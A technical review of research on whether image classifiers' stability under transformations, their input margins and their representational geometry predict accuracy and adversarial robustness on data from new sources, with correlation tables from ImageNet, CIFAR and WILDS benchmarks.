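Deng and colleagues' measure, effective invariance, weights agreement by confidence. If a classifier gives an image and its transformed copy the same label, the score is √(p · pₜ), where p and pₜ are its confidences in that label for the image and the copy. Otherwise the score is zero. Two matching predictions with confidence 0.3 therefore score only 0.3, although a simple count would treat them as full agreement. For rotation, Deng and colleagues average the scores for turns of 90°, 180° and 270°.

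The study measured effective invariance in 150 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, ranging from older convolutional networks to newer vision transformers. Of these, 100 were trained on the ImageNet training set alone, 15 also used large collections of unlabelled images, and 35 were first trained on much larger datasets. The table gives Pearson's r and Spearman's ρ between effective invariance and accuracy. ImageNet-V2, which has three versions, is a newer set of images collected to resemble the original. ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs chosen because a standard network misclassified them.

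| Test set | Rotation, r | Rotation, ρ | Colour removal, r | Colour removal, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.929 | 0.927 | 0.868 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.921 to 0.938 | 0.926 to 0.943 | 0.865 to 0.900 | 0.824 to 0.876 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.915 | 0.897 | 0.841 | 0.825 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.928 | 0.846 | 0.940 | 0.900 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.910 | 0.778 | 0.880 | 0.703 |

For rotation, r ranges from 0.915 to 0.938 and ρ from 0.846 to 0.943 on the first six test sets (counting ImageNet-V2 as three), which is high for a pool with so many architectures and training methods. In a separate pool of 90 CIFAR-10 classifiers, r and ρ both exceeded 0.90 for rotation and 0.83 for colour removal, including on two test sets from other sources.

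ImageNet-R is the only test set in the table on which stability under colour removal predicts accuracy better than stability under rotation does. Deng and colleagues point out that its images differ from the training photographs in style, so insensitivity to colour should be useful there. If so, the best transformation for predicting accuracy depends on how the test data differ from the training data, which someone choosing a model may not know in advance.

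How well invariance predicts accuracy depends heavily on how invariance is defined. Another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the full lists of class probabilities for the original and the copy, and is zero when the lists are identical. A low divergence should therefore go with high accuracy, giving a negative correlation. The correlation was strongly negative on the ImageNet validation set (r = −0.861), but much weaker on ImageNet-A (−0.297) and ImageNet-R (−0.173), and slightly positive on ImageNet-Sketch (+0.131).

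Deng and colleagues attribute this to hard images, for which a classifier often spreads its probability thinly over many classes. Two such distributions are similar even if their most likely classes differ. In one of the paper's examples, the two labels differ and the divergence is 0.029. In another, the labels agree with high confidence but the divergence is 0.076, so by this measure the first case is more stable.

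The same comparison raises the possibility that effective invariance works mainly because it includes confidence. For a network built to respond identically to an image at every angle, p always equals pₜ and the labels always agree, so its rotation score is its average confidence. Deng and colleagues warn that the trend they found may not hold for such networks.

They also tested whether invariance predicts accuracy when the model stays fixed and the dataset varies. For each of three networks, they compared invariance and accuracy across the test sets of ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as noise and blur. For both transformations, r exceeded 0.93 and ρ exceeded 0.95. A user could therefore estimate how much a given kind of damage reduces a known model's accuracy. But all of these test sets start from the same photographs, and damage that makes an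 image harder to recognise is likely to make the predicted label less stable too. This makes prediction much easier than it would be for images from a new hospital or a new camera.

### Evidence from similar test images

Any score that relies on stability and confidence will be too high for a confident, stable mistake. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Model Generalization in Vicinity*, try to correct for this by looking at how the model treats similar images. For each test image, their method finds other images in the test set that receive the same label after rotation. It then replaces the image's own score with a weighted average:

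new score of image i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · scoreⱼ / Σⱼ wᵢⱼ

The weight wᵢⱼ is the dot product of the two images' class probabilities, so images with similar outputs count more. The result, averaged over the test set, is the vicinal risk proxy. It works with effective invariance, confidence or any other score that applies to single images.

In one example from ImageNet-R, a model misclassifies an image with a confidence of 0.991. Its confidences on four similar images are 0.207, 0.217, 0.721 and 0.525, with weights of 0.653, 0.766, 0.815 and 0.785, which gives a weighted average of 0.431. A second model classifies the image correctly with a confidence of 0.245, and its weighted average over similar images is 0.839. The weighted averages therefore rank the two models correctly on this image, unlike the original confidences.

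Liu and colleagues tested 140 ImageNet models, 101 CIFAR-10 models and 35 models trained on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The table gives Spearman's ρ between each measure and accuracy. Two of the comparison methods use labelled validation data from the original source. Difference of confidences is validation accuracy minus the fall in average confidence on the new data. Thresholded confidence is the share of new images whose confidence is above a cut-off learned from the validation data.

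| Test set | Average confidence | Effective invariance | Effective invariance with similar images | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.464 | 0.645 | 0.692 | 0.761 | 0.436 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.625 | 0.814 | 0.931 | 0.862 | 0.887 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.711 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.919 | 0.915 |
| ObjectNet | 0.777 | 0.949 | 0.972 | 0.834 | 0.860 |
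| ImageNet-Blur | 0.730 | 0.831 | 0.857 | 0.776 | 0.867 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.501 | 0.884 | 0.881 | 0.979 | 0.990 |
| CINIC-10 | 0.887 | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.953 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.972 | 0.905 | 0.886 | 0.985 | 0.982 |
| iWildCam | 0.445 | 0.362 | 0.393 | 0.532 | 0.526 |

Similar images help effective invariance on seven of the nine test sets, most of all on ImageNet-R. The exceptions are ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1, which closely resemble the training data.

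In the table, effective invariance also beats average confidence on seven test sets, often by a wide margin, so label agreement adds information beyond confidence. Without using similar images, however, effective invariance is the best of the four basic methods only on ObjectNet, where the photographers deliberately varied the objects' rotation and the viewpoint. It is the worst of the four on iWildCam, where the difference between sources arises naturally.

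The improvement from using similar images is little evidence about smoothness in the input, because images count as similar when the model gives them similar outputs, even if they look nothing alike. In a test on ImageNet-A, leaving rotation out of the weights lowered ρ only from 0.713 to 0.705, while weighting all images with the same label equally lowered it to 0.659. The improvement seems to come mostly from pooling many noisy scores. Pooling would not help with a systematic error, such as labelling blond men as not blond, because the model would make the same error on most of the similar images.

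### Forecasts from the original source alone

All these measures need unlabelled examples from the new source. When there are none yet, researchers have to predict performance using data from the original source. The 2020 competition Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning posed a version of this problem. Entrants received trained image classifiers with their training data and had to rank the classifiers by how well they would do on unseen images from the same source. The runners-up measured how well each network performed on altered copies of its training images, which is close to measuring label stability.

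Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, used the competition's 550 networks, in eight groups, to test the distance that matters in an attack. The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the label changes. They estimated it as

d = (Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / ‖∇Sᵢ − ∇Sⱼ‖

where Sᵢ is the score of the correct class and Sⱼ the score of a rival. This is the ratio m/L from the theory, with the slope at the input in place of a guaranteed limit. They averaged it over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. All the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so differences in fit could not explain the result.

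Ordinary input margins predicted generalisation only weakly. Mouton and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.24 over the eight groups, equivalent to ordering about 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In two groups the correlation was negative.

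Their explanation uses the black border around MNIST digits. The border pixels are zero in every training image, so a network's response to changes there does not affect its accuracy, but the nearest label change may lie in exactly that direction. They therefore searched only along the directions in which the training images vary most, found by principal component analysis. Three to eight directions were enough, depending on the dataset. They also replaced the single-step estimate with a search that moves towards the boundary in small steps. The average correlation rose to 0.66, or about 83% of pairs, and improved in seven of the eight groups.

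Margins along directions in which the images vary less were worse predictors, and in one group the correlation became negative. The boundaries were also much closer in those directions, which Mouton and colleagues think partly explains why networks are vulnerable to attack. An attacker can use any direction, while new images from the same source vary mostly along a few. A network could therefore have large margins in the directions that matter for accuracy and tiny ones in others, so a score that predicts accuracy may not predict adversarial vulnerability at all.

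Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for warning signs in the last hidden layer. They trained five main architectures on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, penalties on large weights and random seeds. Training accuracy always exceeded 99%, and test accuracy was between 88% and 95%. They froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise new classes, mainly those of CIFAR-100. "Out of domain" here means that both the images and the labels are new, and the linear classifier learns from labelled examples of them. A correlation in this setting does not show that the original classifier stays accurate on familiar classes from a new source.

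One of their markers is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the activity for one class occupies:

PR = (Σλₙ)² / Σλₙ²

where λₙ is the n-th variance in the eigenspectrum for that class. If there are ten variances and they fall with a spectral exponent of 1, the ratio is about 5.5. With an exponent of 2 it is about 2.2. Faster decay therefore means fewer dimensions. Chou and colleagues compute the ratio within each class, whereas the spectral exponent of Jiang and colleagues covers the images of all classes together, so the two need not move together.

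Their preferred markers give more weight to the points that matter for telling classes apart. Effective dimension D is a weighted count of directions of this kind. Effective utility Ψ runs from 0 to 1 and is low if the network has compressed its classes more than separation requires. Together with the relative spread R of each class, they determine the number of random dimensions in which the classes remain separable about half the time:

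N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

Here P is the number of classes. Halving D halves N_crit, so low-dimensional classes are easier to separate. One might therefore expect a low D to be a good sign.

Chou and colleagues found that, within each of the five architectures, networks with a higher effective dimension tended to be more accurate on CIFAR-100, whose classes were new to them (r between 0.68 and 0.95). The correlations with in-domain accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.76. They suggest that a network with very compact classes has discarded detail that the new classes require. The correlation with accuracy on new classes holds only among networks that have learned the original task about equally well, because untrained networks also have a high dimension but generalise poorly.

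The pattern did not hold for corrupted versions of the original images, which keep the same classes. In-domain test accuracy was the strongest predictor there, though it was not always reliable.

Chou and colleagues next applied their markers to 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. Their table lists predictions for 14 of the architectures, and 13 of these favour the older weights. Tested on nine other image datasets, this gives 126 predictions, of which 92 (73.02%) were correct. They report 37.22% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy. That percentage corresponds to 67 of 180, the number of comparisons for all 20 architectures, so the two figures do not appear to cover the same cases. On the 126 comparisons alone, choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been right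 about a third of the time, which makes the difference slightly larger.

However, the 126 predictions are far from independent. Eight of the 14 architectures are from the RegNet family, and the markers' predictions were correct in 58 of 72 cases (81%) for these, compared with 34 of 54 (63%) for the other six. For the largest vision transformer, they were correct on only one of nine datasets. A change in training method that happened to harm transfer in the RegNets could explain much of the markers' success.

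Lee and colleagues argue that different geometric measures imply different predictions about failure, so a forecaster has to choose one measure. They add that several geometric explanations may fit the same failure.

### What else could produce the correlation

A strong correlation between stability and accuracy is enough to justify choosing a model by its stability, as long as the candidates resemble the models used to measure the correlation. It doesn't show that stability causes accuracy, because something else, such as a better training set, could raise both.

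Among the 150 ImageNet models, most of those trained only on ImageNet cluster at low accuracy on ImageNet-A and on heavily blurred images, while the models trained on more data spread out along a rising line. Much of the correlation on these test sets therefore comes from the models with extra data.

A strong correlation across a pool of models can hide the opposite trend within groups. In an invented pool of eight models, four standard models have invariances of 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36 and accuracies of 16%, 14%, 12% and 10%. Four models trained on more data have invariances of 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66 and accuracies of 56%, 54%, 52% and 50%. Over the whole pool, r is 0.97 and ρ is 0.52, but within each group the more invariant model is always less accurate. A user could use invariance to identify the models trained on more data, which the user may already know, but choosing the most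 invariant model would give them the worst model of the better group.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) gives direct evidence that data and scale affect stability. It examined equivariance under small shifts, meaning that when the image moves, the network's response moves with it or, for a class label, stays the same. Networks with smaller equivariance errors had higher test accuracy. Convolutional networks, which are designed to handle shifts, had errors no smaller than those of other designs with the same accuracy. Training set size, model size and training method had much larger effects on equivariance than architectural changes aimed at improving it. All three can also affect accuracy, so any of them could be a common cause of higher accuracy and smaller equivariance errors.

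The correlation also depends on the type of transformation and where in the network stability is measured. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) computed rank correlations between ImageNet accuracy and equivariance at different depths. The correlation was almost perfect for shifts in the final part of the networks, but there was little correlation for rotations. Deng and colleagues found a ρ of 0.927 for rotation on the same validation set, but they measured the stability of the final label and its confidence rather than of internal activity. Whether networks that are more stable under rotation are also more accurate therefore depends on how stability is measured.

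Accuracy on the original source is another possible common factor. Among standard models, those that do better on familiar data usually do better on new data as well. Any measure that tracks in-domain accuracy will then appear to predict out-of-domain accuracy, even if it contains no further information. The partial correlation shows how much is left once in-domain accuracy is held fixed:

r(s, o | d) = (r_so − r_sd · r_do) / √((1 − r_sd²) · (1 − r_do²))

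Deng and colleagues report correlations with nothing held fixed, so their coefficients cannot show how much invariance helps predict out-of-domain accuracy once in-domain accuracy is known. Suppose invariance has a correlation of 0.90 with out-of-domain accuracy and 0.93 with in-domain accuracy, and the two accuracies have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. The partial correlation between invariance and out-of-domain accuracy, holding in-domain accuracy fixed, is then only 0.14. The three starting values are invented, but the 0.93 matches what Deng and colleagues found for rotation on the ImageNet validation set.

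Stability could still be useful where in-domain accuracy is misleading or unavailable. In-domain accuracy can mislead when comparing standard supervised models with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. According to *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking* (2024), the two kinds follow different linear trends between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, so a user who compared them by ImageNet accuracy alone could easily choose the model that does worse out of domain. A pool that contains both kinds is therefore a stronger test of a stability measure than a pool of standard models.

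Researchers can also design comparisons that reduce confounding. The organisers of the 2020 competition scored each measure by how much information it gave about the difference between training and test accuracy once certain training settings were known. A measure that only detected depth, for example, would score low. The margins of Mouton and colleagues, restricted to the main directions of the data, scored an average of 27.03 on the four held-out groups, against 22.92 for the competition's winning method. Yet depth still affected them. In one group, the same margin corresponded to different accuracies in networks with two and with six convolutional layers.

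In a smaller comparison, Deng and colleagues tested 17 versions of one architecture, ResNet-50. Fourteen had been trained partly on heavily altered images, and three had been trained on more real images. On the ImageNet validation set and ImageNet-R, the first group followed the usual line between invariance and accuracy. On ImageNet-A, the first group departed from the line, while the three networks trained on more real images stayed on it. Three networks are weak evidence, but the result suggests that the accuracy at a given level of invariance depends on how the network acquired that invariance.

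## Independent tests on many datasets

Most of the correlations above come from researchers testing their own measure, usually on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues proposed no predictor of their own, and built ODP-Bench to compare existing ones under the same conditions. They gathered 1,444 trained classifiers and 29 out-of-domain test sets, and ran ten predictors that need no labels from the new source. One was neighborhood invariance, the share of an input's transformed copies that the classifier gives the most common label, averaged over inputs. For each test set, they calculated Spearman's ρ between each predictor's scores and the true accuracies of a pool of models with different architectures.

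The pool for the ImageNet variants contains 109 public models of many designs. For nine other datasets, each pool has only 30 models, with five training runs for every combination of two architectures and three sets of starting weights. These models form six groups whose members differ only in random seed. If the groups do not overlap in accuracy, a predictor that orders the groups correctly and guesses within them has an expected ρ of 0.97. A coefficient from such a pool therefore mostly shows whether a predictor can rank the six groups. With six unrelated points, ρ is above 0.8 or below −0.8 about 6% of the time. For six of the nine datasets, the published figure is an average over three or four pools with different test domains, which makes it somewhat more dependable.

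### Results by type of shift

The table gives ρ between neighborhood invariance and accuracy on the 27 image datasets. The two text datasets have no score.

| What changes | ρ on each dataset |
|---|---|
| Artificial damage | CIFAR-100-C 0.868, CIFAR-10-C 0.818, ImageNet-C 0.790, TinyImageNet-C 0.530 |
| Visual style | OfficeHome 0.912, ImageNet-R 0.859, ImageNet-Sketch 0.846, PACS 0.825, DomainNet 0.235 |
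| Data collection | CINIC-10 0.867, ImageNet-V2 0.845, STL-10 0.825, CIFAR-10.2 0.800, CIFAR-10.1 0.766, VLCS 0.699, Camelyon17 −0.513 |
| Camera location | ObjectNet 0.875, iWildCam 0.540, TerraInc 0.355 |
| Background | NICO++ 0.929, Waterbirds −0.194 |
| Time or region | ImageNet-Vid 0.556, FMoW 0.299 |
| Selection of hard photographs | ImageNet-A 0.818 |
| Experimental batch | RxRx1 −0.538 |
| Demographic group | CelebA 0.027, CheXpert −0.786 |

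The correlation between neighborhood invariance and accuracy exceeds 0.7, Yu and colleagues' threshold for an effective predictor, on 15 of the 27 datasets. It is weak on DomainNet, whose six styles range from photographs to quick line drawings, and on the satellite images of FMoW. It is negative on four datasets, where the more stable models tended to be less accurate.

The type of shift explains little of this variation. Background changes produce both the highest coefficient in the table, on NICO++, and a negative one, on Waterbirds. Yu and colleagues suggest that a new background in NICO++ mostly changes what the images look like and doesn't change how they relate to their labels. In the Waterbirds training set, the background correlates with the label because most waterbirds appear over water, but the test set consists of waterbirds on land.

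The origin of the dataset matters more. Fourteen of the 27 are variants of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, which earlier studies mostly tested on, and neighborhood invariance is effective on 12 of them. It is effective on three of the other 13, and on none of the four image datasets from WILDS, where the change of source is one that occurs in ordinary practice. One of these four is Camelyon17, the lymph node slides from several hospitals. Choosing a tumour classifier from the models tested by its stability on the new hospital's slides would probably have meant getting one of the less accurate ones.

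### Comparison with confidence and agreement

Neighborhood invariance was among the four best predictors overall. Two of the others, thresholded confidence and model agreement, are useful comparisons because they work quite differently.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose the cut-off for thresholded confidence so that the share of validation examples above it equals the validation accuracy. If a classifier is right on 90% of validation images, and 90% of all validation images have a confidence above 0.62, the cut-off is 0.62. If 71% of the images from a new hospital exceed that cut-off, the predicted accuracy is 71%. Model agreement requires several models because it uses how often they give the same label to the same unlabelled input.

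The coefficients that Yu and colleagues published give the following comparison on the 27 image datasets.

| | Neighborhood invariance | Thresholded confidence | Model agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective on CIFAR and ImageNet variants | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Effective on other image datasets | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Negative coefficients | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean ρ | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
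| ImageNet-A | 0.818 | 0.503 | 0.197 |
| DomainNet | 0.235 | 0.841 | 0.433 |
| FMoW | 0.299 | 0.964 | 0.859 |
| RxRx1 | −0.538 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.513 | 0.296 | −0.637 |
| Waterbirds | −0.194 | 0.219 | 0.473 |
| CelebA | 0.027 | 0.392 | 0.162 |
| CheXpert | −0.786 | 0.052 | −0.530 |

On the CIFAR and ImageNet variants, neighborhood invariance is about as reliable as the other two predictors. On the other datasets, it is effective half as often as they are. Its one clear success is on ImageNet-A, where it is the only one of the ten predictors to exceed 0.7. It is also the best of the ten on STL-10 and CINIC-10.

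Lee and colleagues' view that neighborhood invariance works where other methods fail holds on ImageNet-A but not on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells from different experimental batches. Six of the ten predictors are effective on RxRx1, while neighborhood invariance has a negative score. The failure therefore comes from the measure rather than from some general difficulty of the data. The transformations may be unsuitable, since recolouring is harmless in most photographs but may destroy information in a fluorescence image. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

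A measure with a very high ρ may still be of limited use for choosing a model, because it can be much better at separating good models from bad ones than at ordering the good ones. In one NICO++ setting, thresholded confidence had a ρ of 0.952 over the whole pool but only 0.455 among the ten models it ranked highest.

### Stable but wrong

The predictors fail most consistently on Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, where all ten together produce only two coefficients above 0.7. On each dataset, Yu and colleagues tested the models on the group for which earlier work had found the worst performance: waterbirds on land, blond men, and women whose chest X-rays show illness. On CelebA's celebrity portraits, networks learn to treat a male face as evidence against blond hair. A blond man's face looks just as male after slight cropping, so networks give the transformed copies the same wrong label, "not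 blond".

A short calculation shows how this can turn the correlation negative. All the test images of blond men have the same correct label, and there are only two labels to choose from. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model gives the correct label to each image, and to each transformed copy, with the same probability a. Its accuracy is then a, and with many copies per image its neighborhood invariance is close to

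max(a, 1 − a)

Models with accuracies of 10%, 30% and 50% have invariances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so accuracy and invariance are perfectly negatively correlated. The correlation is perfectly positive for models with accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90%, whose invariances are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Real images vary in difficulty, so the correlations in real pools of models will be weaker. But if most models in a pool get more than half of the group wrong, the more stable models will tend to make more errors. The extreme case is a classifier that always answers "not blond", which is perfectly stable and always wrong about blond men.

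To check whether the predictors fail simply because these test sets are narrow, Yu and colleagues scored five of them separately on each of the seven categories of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These categories are also narrow but have no strong spurious correlation. The coefficients for neighborhood invariance stayed between 0.760 and 0.851, close to the 0.825 for PACS as a whole, and Yu and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations play a key role in the failures. The control is imperfect, because PACS has seven labels rather than two and its categories weren't chosen as the ones where the models did worst. Also, the accuracies plotted for PACS art paintings run from roughly 55% to 90%, and stability and accuracy would be expected to rise together in that range anyway.

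Model agreement has the same weakness, since networks trained on the same portraits are likely to misclassify blond men in the same way. Its ρ on CelebA is only 0.162.

Camelyon17 may involve another kind of stable error. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can be consistently confident while predicting only a few classes. A tumour classifier that labelled nearly every patch from a new hospital healthy would be very stable and would miss most tumours. One of the ten predictors, confidence optimal transport, compares the mix of predicted labels with the mix in the validation data. It reached 0.796 on Camelyon17, which fits this explanation. The same predictor scored between −0.786 and −0.960 on the three datasets with spurious correlations. Each of those test sets contains a single class, so it would rate a model poorly for predicting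 every label correctly, because the predictions would not match the validation mix.

### Robust to small changes, but using the wrong feature

Resistance to small attacks, another form of smoothness, shares this problem with label stability. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that such resistance can encourage a model to use spurious features.

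Their analysis concerns linear models, and a simplified case gives the idea. Suppose that the shape of a bird and the background behind it are two numbers, and that in the training data both equal the value the model has to predict. A model could use the shape alone, with weights of 1 and 0, or average the two, with weights of ½ and ½. An attacker who can move the pair by a Euclidean distance ε changes the output of the shape-only model by up to ε. The averaging model changes by at most

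ε · √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71ε

The averaging model is smoother, and it is just as accurate unless a bird appears against an unusual background. If the attacker can instead shift each number by ε, the output of either model can change by ε, so using the background gives no protection. Using the background helps again if its number varies on a larger scale than the shape number. For example, if the background number is three times the target value, a weight of ⅓ is enough, and the output of a model that uses only the background changes by at most ε/3.

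Moayeri and colleagues then examined twenty networks trained on adversarial examples, using five image datasets, including Waterbirds and ObjectNet. These networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did, and the effect was larger when training used Euclidean attacks, as the theory predicts. They also found that a spurious correlation can improve accuracy under attack as long as it holds in the test data. So the same change in what a network relies on can make it harder to attack and worse on data from a new source.

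### Why no label-free forecast works everywhere

Garg and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. Even with complete knowledge of the original source and of the unlabelled inputs from the new one, we cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new source without an assumption about the shift that fixes how labels relate to inputs there. As an example, they show that two common assumptions give different answers from the same data.

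An invented example shows the conflict. A classifier labels a tissue patch as a tumour whenever it has a dark spot. Half of the training patches are tumours, and spots appear in 90% of tumour patches and 30% of healthy ones, so the classifier labels 80% of the training patches correctly. At a new hospital, 84% of patches have a spot.

- If tumours look the same but are more common, they must make up 90% of the new patches. Accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 88%.
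- If a spot means what it did before, then 75% of patches with a spot are tumours and 87.5% of patches without one are healthy. Accuracy is then 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875, or 77%.

The unlabelled patches, the classifier's answers and their stability could be identical in both cases, so any forecast based on them must be the same. With two labels, swapping every true label turns an accuracy of a into 1 − a, which reverses the accuracy ranking of the whole pool of models but leaves every stability score unchanged. Neighborhood invariance therefore depends on an assumption about the shift, roughly that the labels a model gives stably are usually right, and spurious correlations violate it.

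*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* adds CLIP, a large network that learned from images paired with text, as a second model with different training from the classifier. The method mixes the two models' class probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and scores each image by how well the classifier's prediction matches the mixture. Its accuracy estimates were off by 6.53 percentage points on average, against 6.72 for the best method that used only the classifier's own outputs. The improvement is small and depends on the choice of second model, since the error was 7.32 with a different image-text network.

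### Corruption severity, pretraining and architecture

The coefficients for ImageNet-C and TinyImageNet-C in the first table come from the most severe of five levels of image damage. Yu and colleagues also tested the milder levels and found that ρ fell as the damage increased. Severity cannot fully explain the weaker results on these two datasets, though, because NICO++ and ObjectNet also differ strongly from their training data, and neighborhood invariance predicts accuracy well on both.

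On PACS, they compared three kinds of pretraining, the training that sets a network's starting weights. Neighborhood invariance predicted accuracy worst among models pretrained with labels, better among those pretrained with MoCo, which learns from images without labels, and best among those pretrained with CLIP. Yu and colleagues suggest that pretraining without class labels makes models less overconfident. This explanation fits thresholded confidence better than neighborhood invariance, which does not use confidence.

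The measure also predicted less well for vision transformers than for ResNet-50, a smaller convolutional network. Of the four best predictors, only thresholded confidence did better for the transformers. The transformers differ from ResNet-50 in both size and design, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

They then repeated the PACS test on models trained with four methods intended to improve accuracy on new domains. The average ρ across all ten predictors rose from 0.553 to between 0.569 and 0.620, but ρ for neighborhood invariance fell under every method, from 0.825 to between 0.728 and 0.798. These modest differences suggest that stability is less informative once training has deliberately changed how models respond to new domains.

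### Does adversarial robustness survive new data?

All the tests so far concern accuracy on unaltered images. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adversarial robustness carries over to data from a new source. They did not measure smoothness, so their results are not evidence that it predicts robustness. The results are still relevant, because predicting robustness on familiar data is much less useful if that robustness disappears when the data change.

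They tested 706 robust models, 187 of them from published work, on 23 dataset shifts: eight natural changes of source and 15 types of artificial damage. They also tested the models against six types of attack that were generally not used in training. Two of these are ordinary attacks with a larger size limit or a different measure of distance, and the other four include recolouring and slight warping of the image. The table shows the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points, for three training set-ups. It also shows a projected ceiling, found by extending the trend among existing models to a hypothetical one with 100% robust accuracy on familiar data.

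| Attack used in training | Fall on new data | Fall under unfamiliar attacks | Ceiling on new data | Ceiling under unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel by up to 8/255 | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance up to 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, each pixel by up to 4/255 | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

The ceilings are rough estimates because the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the first group reached only 70.7% on familiar data, and the trend may not continue as far as the ceilings. That model fell to 44.4% on new data and 35.8% under unfamiliar attacks. Li and colleagues observe that more robust models lose more. Averaged over both kinds of change, this model lost about 31 points, while the weakest model they list lost 18. However, both lost a little over 40% of their starting scores.

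Models mostly keep their robustness ranking when the dataset changes. Under most dataset shifts, a linear fit to robust accuracy on familiar data explains more than 90% of the variation in robust accuracy on new data. The relation is much weaker for fog, contrast changes, noise and ImageNet-A. Some methods also depart sharply from the trend, including one that lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9. A smoothness measure that correctly ranked models by robustness on familiar data should therefore also rank them fairly well on data from many new sources, though no one has tested this directly.

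Robustness to attacks of one size or distance measure predicted robustness to another reasonably well, but this did not extend to new types of attack. Among CIFAR-10 models trained against per-pixel changes, robustness to those changes had almost no relation to robustness against warping. Lipschitz guarantees have a similar limit, since a slight warp can change pixel values a lot.

Li and colleagues also looked for a way to predict robustness without labels. They measured how often pairs of robust models agreed on adversarial examples, and found a nearly perfect linear relation between agreement on familiar data and agreement on new data for CIFAR-10.1 (R² = 0.99) and for one kind of noise (0.95). They infer that model agreement can predict robustness on a new source, as it often predicts accuracy. Two shifts are limited evidence for this, given how badly agreement performed on Camelyon17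 and CheXpert.

Accuracy on new data and resistance to attack can also diverge completely. Li and colleagues tested two leading methods for handling damaged images, CARD-Deck and PLAT, alongside a network with standard adversarial training.

| Model | Clean accuracy, familiar data | Clean accuracy, new data | Robust accuracy, familiar data | Robust accuracy, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
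| PLAT | 94.7% | 80.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Of these three networks, the adversarially trained one has the lowest clean accuracy on new data, but it is the only one with any useful resistance to attack. No single smoothness score could therefore rank them correctly for both purposes.

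## The layer-by-layer experiment of Jiang and colleagues

The tests so far used only a network's labels and confidences, whereas the spectral exponent α comes from the activity of hidden layers. The main evidence linking α to adversarial vulnerability is a 2020 experiment on handwritten digits by Jiang and colleagues, who took the idea from neuroscience.

### The threshold for a smooth code

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded the activity of neurons in awake mice looking at natural images. Each recording covered about 10,000 neurons and 2,800 images. The variance along the n-th principal component of the activity was roughly proportional to 1/n, so α was close to 1. Natural images also have a power-law spectrum, but the pattern persisted after the researchers removed it from the images.

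Stringer and colleagues see this as a compromise. Neurons carry the most information when their activity spreads evenly over many directions (a small α), but they are most robust when it is concentrated in a few (a large α). Mathematically, the mapping from images to activity also cannot be smooth if the images vary along d dimensions and α is below 1 + 2/d. It is instead a fractal, jagged at every scale, so two almost identical images can produce very different activity.

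A model from Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, makes it easy to see where the threshold comes from. The stimulus is a single angle θ, such as the orientation of a line. The neurons come in pairs, and the n-th pair responds with

n^(−α/2) · cos(nθ) and n^(−α/2) · sin(nθ)

The variance of each response is proportional to n^(−α). Differentiating with respect to θ multiplies the size of each response by n, so the squared slope of the whole population's activity is

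Σ n² · n^(−α) = Σ n^(2−α)

With α = 4, this sum stays below 1.65 however many pairs there are. With α = 2, every pair adds 1, so 10,000 pairs give a squared slope of 10,000, even though the later pairs add almost nothing to the total variance. For one-dimensional stimuli, the sum stays finite only if α is greater than 3. For d-dimensional stimuli, the threshold is 1 + 2/d. It falls with more dimensions because many more patterns share similar frequencies, so the frequency of the n-th component grows only like n^(1/d). The threshold is 2 for d = 2 and 1.2 for d = 10, and it approaches 1 as d grows.

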